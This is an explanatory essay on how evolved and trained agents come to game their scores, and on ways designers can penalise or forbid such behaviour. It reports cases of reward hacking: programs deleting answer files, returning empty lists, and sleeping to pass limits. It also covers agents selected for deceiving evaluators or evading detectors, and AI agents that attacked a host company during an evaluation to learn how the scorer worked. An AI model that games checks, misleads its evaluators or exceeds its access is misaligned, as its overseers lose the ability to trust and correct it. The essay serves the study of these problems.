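# How to keep evolved and learned agents from acquiring undesirable behaviour

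## Why selection and training reward bad strategies as readily as good ones

An agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in an environment, such as the controller of a walking robot, a player of board games, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Engineers often cannot write down the rule an agent should use to choose its actions, so they use a search process to find it. Evolutionary computation repeatedly copies the agents that score well and makes small random changes to the copies. Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent by trial and error, making actions more likely when reward follows them. In both methods, the designer specifies how to score behaviour, and the search produces the behaviour. Some of it is undesirable, meaning that the designer would reject it on seeing it, whatever its score.

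In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means that an agent scores well in a way the designer did not intend, and the term applies equally well to evolved agents. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) treats the two fields together, arguing that safety problems already arise in evolutionary computation and that knowledge of evolution, both digital and biological, can inform AI safety more widely. Selection and training have more in common than they appear to, because they share some of the same arithmetic.

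### Breeding by score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) explains that an evolutionary algorithm needs copying, variation, and some difference in how many copies each variant leaves. All three are easy to arrange on a computer. The genome is a data structure in memory, such as the list of numbers that sets how a simulated robot moves its legs. The program copies the list and changes a few of the numbers at random. To decide which variants get copied, the experimenter writes a fitness function, which computes a score for each one. For a legged robot with a stable gait, Lehman and colleagues suggest using the distance it walks before it falls.

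A run might start with a few hundred random genomes. The program runs a robot from each one and measures how far it travels. It replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers, or with mixtures of two of them, and measures again. Most alterations make a robot worse, but a few make it better, and after enough rounds the robots usually travel a long way.

Distance is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants. The loop uses only this score, and nothing in it represents a stable gait. Some experimenters leave out the fitness function and let digital organisms compete for processor time or storage, as living things compete for food. These systems still have a score in effect, the number of surviving copies, but the designer doesn't set it directly.

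### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning the thing that changes is the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It is usually a neural network that turns each situation into probabilities, for instance 70% for turning left and 30% for turning right, and the agent acts by drawing from them. A number then comes back from the environment or from a program the designer wrote. This is the reward. A policy-gradient method, one of the main ways of training such a network, changes its weights by a short rule:

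change in weights = step size × reward × (the direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

A large reward adjusts the weights to make the action much more likely, a small reward makes it slightly more likely, and a negative reward makes it less likely. Most implementations subtract the average reward first, so an action becomes more likely only if it earned more than the average.

Reward often arrives only when a game ends or a task finishes, and in the simplest version of the method every action along the way gets credit for the same total. Suppose a chess program shuffles a rook back and forth and goes on to win. The update makes the shuffling more likely, along with the moves that won the game. Over thousands of games, the effects on shuffling cancel out if it was unrelated to winning, but they add up if it tended to occur in games the program won, even if it didn't help win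 them.

As with breeding, the designer's wishes enter the training rule only through the reward. The rest of the rule deals with which action the agent took. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded according to a dirt sensor could earn that reward by cleaning the floor or by covering the sensor, and the update would be calculated the same way in both cases.

### The arithmetic of selection

Evolutionary theorists have a formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, the Price equation, which dates from 1972. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before extending the theory to AI systems that design their own successors. In words:

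change in the average of z = Cov(f / F, z) + mutation term

Here z is any measurable trait, f is an individual's fitness (the number of offspring it leaves), and F is the average of f over the population. The selection term is the covariance (Cov) across the population, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The mutation term measures how far offspring differ from their parents on average, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

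To apply this to cheating, we can set z to 1 for a cheat and 0 for everyone else. The average of z is then p, the share of cheats, and the selection term reduces to p × (1 − p) × (offspring per cheat − offspring per non-cheat) / F.

Suppose cheats are 10% of a population and leave 1.5 offspring for every 1 left by the rest. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05. The selection term is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.05, or 0.043, so the cheats' share rises from 10% to 14.3% in one generation. Counting offspring gives the same result, since 10 cheats leave 15 offspring and 90 others leave 90, and 15 out of 105 is 14.3%. Each generation multiplies the ratio of cheats to non-cheats by 1.5, so cheats are a majority after six generations and about 86% of the population after ten.

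If z = 1 instead marks agents that do the task honestly and unusually well, and they have the same 1.5 offspring, every figure stays the same. Selection favours bad strategies as readily as good ones in the sense that the formula includes how many offspring a trait brings but not why it brings them.

The example assumes that cheats pass on the trick without error. If one in ten of their offspring loses it, and no other offspring acquire it, the mutation term takes 1.4 percentage points off the first generation's gain of 4.3. The cheats then spread more slowly and level off at 70% of the population.

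| Generation | Share of cheats, trick always inherited | Share of cheats, one offspring in ten loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 53.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 69.0% |

With these numbers, the trick would die out only if at least a third of the cheats' offspring lost it each generation. Random copying errors are therefore a poor defence, and errors on that scale would destroy good behaviour too.

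The factor p × (1 − p) is zero when no agent cheats, so selection cannot spread a trick that has not yet appeared. It is also tiny while cheats are rare, so a trick spreads slowly at first. If a trick with the same advantage of 1.5 to 1 appears in one agent out of 1,000 and survives its first few generations, it will still be in under 6% of the population after ten generations, but will reach half about seven generations later. Someone who inspects a handful of agents at generation ten could easily conclude that no agents in the run cheat.

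Policy gradients contain the same factor. Suppose an agent can cheat and earn 1.5 or act honestly and earn 1, and its probability of cheating, p, is a logistic function of a single parameter. The average update to that parameter is p × (1 − p) × (1.5 − 1), times the step size. The speeds differ from those in the table, but the direction and the slow start are the same.

Evolution does not always end at the highest score. Harris shows that average fitness is certain to rise only when mutation is negligible. Under heavy mutation, a population can settle on a broad plateau of moderate fitness rather than a tall, narrow peak, because mutation keeps moving offspring off the peak. He cites experiments with viruses that support this. This should not reassure designers much, because a crude trick may well survive mutation better than a delicate solution.

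### How bad behaviour gets in

Selection rewards a bad strategy most directly when the bad behaviour itself raises the score. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes clear cases from automatic program repair, the use of software to fix other software. One system, GenProg, evolves changes to a faulty program, and its fitness function is the number of user-written tests the changed program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

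In another experiment, the score measured how close a program's output came to the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One variant had deleted the files, and without them the scoring code gave every program full marks. This is an odd case for the Price equation because the variant gained no lead over the others. While every program scores the same, the covariance between score and any trait is zero, so selection stops. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

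Such tricks can arise without a bug or a careless experimenter. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving the intended goal, and random variation is likely to find simple solutions first. When Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in the early 1990s, he defined fitness as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further, because falling is fast and requires no coordination.

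In Harris's mathematical model of evolving AI systems, fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and success at deception, and both can evolve. He suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgement. That would help against agents that score well by misleading a human judge, but it would not have helped with the sorting program, whose tests were already objective.

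Bad behaviour can also arise as a side effect. The covariance in the Price equation is positive whenever a trait accompanies high fitness, whether or not the trait causes it. Christian Gagné and co-workers used evolution to design a system of lenses that beat two families of solutions from a non-evolutionary method by a factor of two, though those solutions had looked likely to be optimal. The evolved design met the formal specification but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Presumably the score didn't favour thickness itself, and the thick glass came along with the optical performance. Lehman and colleagues explain such cases by suggesting that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to rule them out.

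Finally, a behaviour can be neutral, with no effect on the score. Its covariance with fitness is zero, so selection neither spreads nor removes it. In a finite population its share still changes at random, because luck decides which of several equally fit parents leave copies. By a standard result in population genetics, the chance that a neutral variant eventually takes over the population equals its present share, so a harmless-looking quirk in 10% of the agents has a one in ten chance of ending up in all of them. The nearest equivalent in a trained network is its behaviour in situations that never came up in training, because no reward directly shaped what the weights produce there.

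The distinction matters because it determines how much removing a bad behaviour affects the score. If the behaviour is what earns the score, removing it lowers the score, and selection will favour it, or something similar, until the scoring changes. A side effect may be removable with little loss if another design scores nearly as well without it. Neutral behaviour can be removed without lowering the score, but someone has to notice it first, and it can't be detected from the score.

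These anecdotes do not show how common each route is. The editors chose 32 of 90 submissions for their interest, and a collection of surprises leaves out the runs that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. Their long experience gives this opinion some weight, but it is not a count. They also report that in all the program-repair cases the experimenters eventually got properly repaired programs by updating the fitness function or disallowing certain behaviours.

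### The same worry in machine ethics

Philosophers instead asked how to build a machine that behaves well. Machine ethics is the field concerned with building moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach set the field the modest aim of building agents that act as if they were moral agents, and compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

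In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) distinguishes top-down from bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, the designer starts from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, and builds the system to evaluate each course of action by that theory. In a bottom-up approach, the designer creates an environment in which the agent tries things out, learns, and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour. Wallach counts evolution as bottom-up because it selects the agents that best meet some criterion of fitness.

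The outcome then depends on the criterion for success. Wallach thought it unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have, or how to define that goal usefully for a self-organising system. In a shorter piece, Wallach (2007) asked how one would describe the survival of the "most moral", and remarked in passing that greed may be essential to evolution. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) argues that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification. It suggests that a developmental approach to training, modelled on how children acquire a sense of morality, may be the most practicable route, but notes that the process is unreliable even in humans.

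Wallach mentions game theorists and evolutionary psychologists who hold that natural selection may favour some moral principles, including cooperation and fairness. This is consistent with the Price equation, which implies that cooperation spreads where cooperators leave more offspring. The equation gives no reason to expect cooperation where they do not, so the designer still has to ensure that good behaviour is rewarded. A top-down approach does not guarantee good behaviour either, because rules conflict and a machine cannot work out all the consequences of an action.

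Wallach and his colleagues worried about specifying morality, which is an especially hard target. The program-repair experiments suggest that the same problem arises even when specifying a property as simple as being sorted.

The problem persists in recent, far more capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. Whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour remains an open question, and one that METR wants investigators to pursue, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent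 root cause investigations*.

The following sections cover the points at which a designer can intervene when breeding or training an agent, in the order they arise. The designer can write the score so that it penalises bad behaviour, forbid some behaviour outright, change the environment so that bad behaviour brings no advantage, and filter the examples and experience from which the agent learns. The designer can then monitor the run, where some digital organisms have behaved differently when tested, and screen the finished agent before release. Agents that keep changing after release, such as language-model agents that rewrite themselves, need safeguards for longer. The last section considers how much these safeguards achieve together.

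## Writing a score that counts bad behaviour against the agent

As long as a bad behaviour earns points, selection favours it, so the most direct remedy is to change the score. A designer who can measure the behaviour, even roughly, can count it against the agent. The designer must then choose how to combine the measurement with the agent's performance and how much weight to give it.

### Combining performance and conduct

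Suppose a run produces four delivery robots, and the designer knows how many parcels each delivers per day and how often each collides with something.

| Robot | Parcels delivered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 60 | 1 |
| Brisk | 80 | 3 |
| Reckless | 130 | 8 |

A weighted penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each collision. If each parcel earns one point and the penalty is 5 points, the reckless robot wins with 90 points. If the penalty rises to 12, the careful robot wins with 48. A threshold excludes every robot with more than a set number of collisions and ranks the rest by deliveries, so a limit of three collisions puts the brisk robot first.

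The designer can also keep the two measurements separate. Lexicographic ranking compares robots on collisions and uses deliveries only to break ties. The parked robot wins because it never moves and so never hits anything. Counting zero and one collision as a tie would put the careful robot first. Pareto ranking places one robot above another only if it is at least as good on both measurements and better on at least one. No robot in the table meets that condition against any other, so all four go on breeding, including the reckless one. Pareto ranking is useful for finding the available trade-offs, but it won't remove bad behaviour that brings a high score.

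Developers of language models face the same choice, because they often grade open-ended work with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. Suppose a rubric for a coding task has ten one-point items, one of which is that the agent reports its test results truthfully. An agent that invents its results but satisfies the other nine items gets 9 points, while an agent that truthfully reports a failure might get 7, so adding up the points rewards the invention. The designer could instead make truthful reporting a threshold, so that an agent with an untruthful report gets zero for the whole task.

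### What breeders learned about weights and thresholds

Animal breeders have compared these schemes because several traits of a sheep or a hen matter at once. They call a weighted sum of traits an index, and thresholds on each trait independent culling levels. They also use tandem selection, which improves one trait for some generations and then moves on to another. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) reports that Hazel and Lush compared the three methods in 1942 for independent traits of equal importance. They concluded that an index gave the most genetic progress per generation, followed by culling levels and then tandem selection.

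Young extended the comparison to traits of unequal importance and to correlated traits. The importance of a trait, λ, is its economic weight times its heritability (the share of the variation that parents pass on) times its standard deviation. For uncorrelated traits, the gains per generation are:

tandem selection: I × λ₁

index: I × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

culling levels: i₁λ₁ + i₂λ₂ + …

Here, I is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above the average, and i₁ and i₂ are the same measure for the animals that pass each trait's own threshold. With two equally important traits, the index gains √2 times as much as tandem selection, or 41% more. It gains 12% more than culling levels when the breeder keeps a fifth of the animals, and 9% more when the breeder keeps a twentieth.

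The index does better because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. A breeder who uses culling levels discards a sheep that has superb wool but falls just short on body weight, while a breeder who uses an index would keep it. The difference grows when the traits are negatively correlated. Young found that, for two equally important traits with a correlation of −0.5, the index gained 22% more than culling levels if the breeder kept a tenth of the animals, and 43% more if the breeder kept half.

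A designer whose agents perform better by cheating is in a similar position, since better performance then comes with worse conduct. But Young measured success as total economic gain, in which extra wool compensates for a lighter animal. The result favours an index only where the designer would accept that sort of exchange. Few people would accept a robot that runs into pedestrians because it delivers more parcels. For them, the breeders' figures are better read as an estimate of how much gain is lost by using a threshold, and the loss is modest under strong selection on uncorrelated traits. Young also cautions that the comparison assumes linear relationships throughout.

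Thresholds can also fail when they are tuned to maximise a total score. Young calculated which thresholds give the greatest total gain. If one trait is three times as important as the other and the breeder keeps a fifth of the animals, the best threshold on the lesser trait excludes 9% of the animals. If it is four times as important, the best threshold excludes none. A designer who tunes an agent's thresholds this way could therefore end up with a conduct threshold that excludes nothing, without noticing.

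Including a trait in an index does not guarantee that the trait will improve. Using published figures for sheep, Young worked out that an index for fleece weight and crimp (the waves in a wool fibre) would lower the crimp number in later generations. Kempthorne and Nordskog dealt with this kind of problem in *Restricted Selection Indices* (1959). They looked for the weights that give the most progress on the chosen traits while keeping the expected change in a restricted trait at zero. A poultry breeder, for example, might want to hold egg size constant while improving other traits.

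Suppose agents' performance and tendency to cheat each have a variance of 1 across the population, half of it inherited, and a covariance of 0.2, all of it inherited. If the designer selects on performance alone and the parents are one standard deviation above average, performance rises by 0.5 in the next generation and cheating rises by 0.2. If the designer instead selects equally strongly on the index performance − b × cheating, the change in cheating is proportional to 0.2 − 0.5b, which is zero when b is 0.4. With that weight, performance rises by 0.42, which is 16% less than when selecting on performance alone.

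The calculation gives the designer the minimum penalty that stops cheating from increasing, which here is b = 0.4. At b = 0.2, cheating still rises at about half its former rate, even though every act of cheating lowers the score. The required weight depends on how strongly cheating and performance are inherited together, not on how bad the designer thinks cheating is. A weight of 0.4 only holds existing cheating at its current level, and reducing it requires a larger b. The calculation is also limited because the covariances change as the population evolves and don't account for tricks that have not yet appeared.

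### How large a fine

In the breeding example, we assumed that the designer could measure cheating. In practice, a detector misses some cheating agents and wrongly flags some honest ones. Suppose cheating gains an agent 30 points, and the detector catches a cheating agent half the time and flags an honest one 5% of the time. A fine then lowers a cheating agent's expected score by half the fine, and an honest agent's by a twentieth of it.

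| Fine | Expected cost to a cheat | Expected cost to an honest agent | Net advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | −15 |

A fine of 50 costs the cheat 22.5 points more than the honest agent, which is less than the 30 points gained, so cheating still pays. A fine of 100 costs the cheat 45 points more, and cheating no longer pays. In general:

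smallest effective fine = gain from cheating / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% would lower the smallest effective fine from 66.7 to 35.3. A better detector therefore lets the designer use a smaller fine, which matters because large fines also cause harm.

Doubling the fine from 50 points to 100 doubles an honest agent's average loss to false alarms, from 2.5 points to 5. This matters because a detector is more likely to flag behaviour that looks unusual, and an agent has to try unusual things to improve. If the detector flagged all honest behaviour equally often, every honest agent would lose the same amount on average, and the loss would hardly matter. Suppose an unfamiliar but honest method earns 10 points more than the usual one, and the detector flags it 20% of the time instead of 5%. With a fine of 50, the extra false alarms take away 7.5 points,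 so the method is still worth adopting. With a fine of 100, they take away 15 points, so training steers the agent away from the new method. The larger fine stops this improvement as well as the cheating, and the agent may settle into a narrow set of safe habits before it has discovered much.

These calculations use averages, which suits a policy gradient because its updates follow average reward over many attempts. The result is different for an evolutionary run that tests each agent once and copies the top scorers. Suppose 10 of 100 otherwise equal agents cheat, and the detector misses about five of them. Those five finish 30 points above everyone else. If the program copies the top 20 agents, five of the parents are cheats, so the share of cheats rises from 10% to 25%. A larger penalty would not change this, because the five cheats at the top were never penalised.

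Repeated testing makes a cheat less likely to outrank an honest agent. If each score is the average of ten independent trials and the fine is 100, a cheat outranks an honest agent with a clean record only if the detector misses the cheating in at least eight trials, which has about a 5.5% chance of happening. Ten trials take ten times as much computing as one.

A penalty also favours cheats that the detector catches less often. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, a penalty of 100 lowers a cheat's average score by only 25 points more than an honest agent's, and cheating again gives the higher score. The same penalty fails to deter cheating that gains 60 points, and any fixed penalty is too small once cheating gains enough. If the detector is a program that watches the agent's behaviour, using its output in the score can also teach the agent to hide what it does, as the section on monitoring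 explains.

### Rewards for progress

Designers often add small intermediate rewards to help an agent learn faster, but this practice, called reward shaping, can itself introduce bad behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, gives the example of Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it gained reward when it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

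Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state of the environment, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, a bicycle that passes through potentials of 0, 1, 2 and back to 0 receives +1, +1 and −2. The lap earns nothing, so circling no longer pays.

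The same cancellation holds for a whole run. In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This requires that the run either continues indefinitely with bounded potentials or ends in a state with zero potential. Every policy that starts from the same state gains or loses the same amount, so shaping leaves their ranking unchanged.

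This helps when the score is right and the agent learns slowly, but it cannot help when the best-scoring policy is a bad one. If cheating scores 130 points, honest work scores 100, and the starting potential is 10, shaping reduces the totals to 120 and 90, so cheating still wins. The designer might try giving a potential of −50 to every state in which the agent has deleted the answer files. The agent then loses 50 points on entering such a state (taking γ as 1), but the formula restores them when it leaves the state or the run ends. If the designer doesn't restore the points, the loss becomes an ordinary penalty and changes which policies score best, which is what is needed here.

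Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. So a designer has to choose between a guarantee that the added reward will do no harm and the ability to stop a bad policy from being optimal.

Shaping can still affect what an agent learns first. Many reinforcement-learning methods keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. In a short run, a well-chosen potential might therefore lead the agent to an honest policy before it discovers the cheat, but the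 designer would be relying on the run ending in time.

### When no proxy is safe

A score with penalties in it is still a proxy, even if it is a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe to optimise, whatever route the search takes. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π according to the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total according to the true reward, which captures everything the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

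J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then improves the score but makes the behaviour worse. If no two policies fit this description, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. If the rooms are instead truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rough guide, the designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail that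 stays in.

That reassurance depends on the robot always cleaning a fixed set of rooms. If it can also act at random, as policies trained by reinforcement learning usually do, the proxy that ignored only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, scores 0.1 on the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, scores 0, although its true value is ten times that of the attic policy.

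Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their main theorem, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The set of all randomised policies contains an open set, so the only unhackable proxies on it are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value.

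The proof relies on the fact that J, the expected total reward, is a weighted sum. It is calculated by multiplying the expected number of visits to each combination of state and action by the reward for that combination, then adding up the results. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which J increases. Suppose that, on a map, the true reward increases to the north and the proxy increases to the north-east. A step of two metres east and one metre south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ, and an open set of policies leaves room to take it.

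The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that add up step by step. It therefore covers weighted penalties but not every culling threshold or lexicographic ranking, though a search can game those too. The definition is also very strict, since a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the true loss is tiny and no search would ever move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens the practical conclusion, but they show that considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum does not make the proxy unhackable.

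*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of the relevant theorem for finite sets of policies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to the true reward. This is hard to use in an evolutionary run, even though the run tests only finitely many agents, because the designer doesn't know in advance which agents it will produce and needs the true reward to check that a proxy is safe. The same paper gives a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in a learned simulation of their environment, with no matching guarantee for finite sets.

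A weaker standard may be more practical. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the agent already in use. They count a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a faulty reward function with feedback, and proves that under certain conditions the repaired function is not hackable in this sense. However, an agent could meet this standard and still have several bad habits, as long as it did no worse overall than the reference policy.

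### Who or what does the scoring

A person can judge an agent's behaviour directly, or a program can measure it, or a model trained on people's judgements can stand in for them. The choice affects whether deception pays. In the model mentioned in the previous section, Harris writes the fitness of a program as

f = f_u(u) + f_d(d)

where f_u is the contribution of usefulness and f_d that of deceiving the evaluator. Under certain conditions, he proves, the population average of each part approaches its maximum. Average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, which is the sum of the two maxima, and neither part can exceed its own maximum to make up for a shortfall in the other. If usefulness can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 0.5, the average total approaches 10.5, and deception reaches its full 0.5. A small payoff may slow the spread of deception, but it does not prevent it.

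The result assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants are all identical to it. Locked copies keep the population from losing what it has gained. The result also assumes that some programs can come close to maximum usefulness and maximum deception at once. This seems the most doubtful condition, since deceiving an evaluator might take resources away from useful work. Such a trade-off can make matters better or worse. Suppose the best honest program scores 10 for usefulness, and the best deceptive one scores 8 for usefulness and 3 for deception. The deceptive program wins by 11 to 10, and the population becomes less useful as well as more deceptive. If deception brought only 1 point, the honest program would win. The model also assumes that people don't respond to what they observe, so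 evaluators never learn to recognise a trick.

Harris tentatively draws two recommendations from the model. The first is to cap the score. In an example he constructs with unlimited fitness, each new record-holder has so many descendants that the failures among them repeatedly make up a large part of the population, even while average fitness soars. The second is to use objective criteria instead of human judgement, though he accepts that agents may still hack them.

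Several documented cases support that concession. Besides the program-repair cases in the previous section, Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that ignored the track and spun in circles collecting power-ups. An evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. In a widely used simulation of a running animal, one agent discovered a cartwheel that beat all earlier performances by so much that it broke the simulator. Skalse and colleagues also describe experiments by Pan and co-workers, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Pan's team built the proxies to study the problem, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary projects fail. But the experiments do show that agents can hack an automated score without a human judge or exceptional bad luck.

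Scores derived from human judgement have failed in the way that Harris describes. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot whose task was to grasp an object, but which moved between the object and the camera. This fooled the reward model, a network that scores behaviour in place of a person. Laidlaw and colleagues add that reward functions learned from human data often generalise poorly to behaviour unlike that in the training data. Optimisation tends to produce such behaviour. In several experiments the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have missed the collapse. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are perhaps better used as aids to training than as targets to optimise.

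Objective criteria also leave out whatever people can judge but programs can't measure. This makes the proxy narrower, and a narrower proxy easily becomes hackable, as the cleaning robot shows. The loss is small for a sorting program, because a good set of tests covers nearly everything the designer wants. For an agent that gives medical advice, an automated test captures much less of what makes the advice good.

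Still, one kind of failure is harder to repair than the other. Anyone who runs a sorting program that returns an empty list can see that it is wrong, and the designer can add a test. But when selection has favoured agents that mislead their evaluators, the agents have become good at misleading the people who would have to notice the fault. Harris's advice therefore seems right for tasks that a test can largely cover, provided that someone also looks at how the agents pass it.

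## Forbidding behaviour outright

A large enough gain outweighs any fixed penalty, so some behaviour needs a hard constraint, a limit that applies however high the agent scores. In an evolutionary run, the program can enforce the limit by not copying agents that break it. Reinforcement learning usually has no population to choose from, so the designer has to build the limit into the training update or block forbidden actions before they take effect.

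### Breeding under a prohibition

The simplest way to forbid a behaviour is to discard every agent that shows it, using the threshold from the previous section. Researchers call this the death penalty, and *Tackling Unit Commitment and Load Dispatch Problems Considering All Constraints* (2019) describes it as the most extreme penalty method. If the program catches every violator, the only violators in each generation are new mutants.

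If the detector is imperfect, a prohibition reduces the average advantage of cheating but may not eliminate it. Suppose a cheat that survives leaves 1.5 offspring for every 1 left by a surviving honest agent, and the detector catches half the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents. Cheats then leave 0.75 offspring on average and honest agents 0.95, so cheating declines. If surviving cheats left more than 1.9 times as many offspring as surviving honest agents, cheating would spread despite the death penalty.

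Discarding violators can also stop the search from reaching good designs. Suppose the limit is three collisions a day and every robot in the first generation exceeds it. A robot with 4 collisions and a robot with 400 are both discarded, so selection cannot favour the one with fewer. *A novel metaheuristic method for solving constrained engineering optimization problems* (2017) compares the forbidden region to a plateau for this reason.

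Forbidding behaviour outright can still hinder the search after legal designs appear. Suppose a robot must be able to stop within two metres, and the best design combines a faster motor with stronger brakes. A robot with only the faster motor can't stop in time, so the program discards it. A robot with only the stronger brakes is legal but heavier, so it loses to its rivals. If each change turns up independently in one offspring in 1,000, both turn up together in one in a million. If the program had kept the fast robot for a few generations, its descendants would have needed only the stronger brakes.

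In 2000, Deb proposed a less strict set of rules for comparing two designs. A legal design beats an illegal one, the higher-scoring design wins if both are legal, and the one that breaks the limits by less wins if both are illegal. With a limit of three collisions, these rules rank the delivery robots from the previous section, from best to worst, in the order brisk, careful, parked, reckless. The rules need no penalty weight. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) describes their use in several families of evolutionary algorithm.

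Deb's rules help when every robot is illegal, because a robot with 4 collisions now beats one with 400. But the fast robot with weak brakes still loses to every legal robot, including one that never moves. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) uses the term over-dominance for penalties strong enough to have this effect.

Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking, also from 2000, sometimes ranks a high-scoring violator above a legal candidate. *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) describes a version in which the program sweeps down the list of candidates, comparing each with the next and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. It compares two legal neighbours on score. If either neighbour is illegal, it compares them on score with probability P_f, which the designer chooses, and otherwise on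 how far each breaks the limits. With P_f at 0.45, the reckless robot beats the parked one in 45% of their comparisons. The ranking depends almost entirely on legality when P_f is near 0 and on score when it is near 1.

A designer can also breed the violators separately. Kimbrough and co-workers published a method in 2008 that keeps two populations, one of legal candidates selected by score and one of illegal candidates selected by how little they break the limits. Each offspring joins whichever population it qualifies for. The fast robot could survive among the violators until a descendant acquired stronger brakes and joined the legal population.

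Stochastic ranking and the second population both breed from violators, and so produce more of them. In a simulation, the extra violators only use up computing time. On physical robots, the consequences could be much more serious, because a robot usually has to break the rule before the program can detect the violation.

### A limit on average cost

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually express a prohibition as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version, as Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define it, adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. A cost function might give 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area and 0 for every other step. With one cost function,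 training looks for the policy π that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

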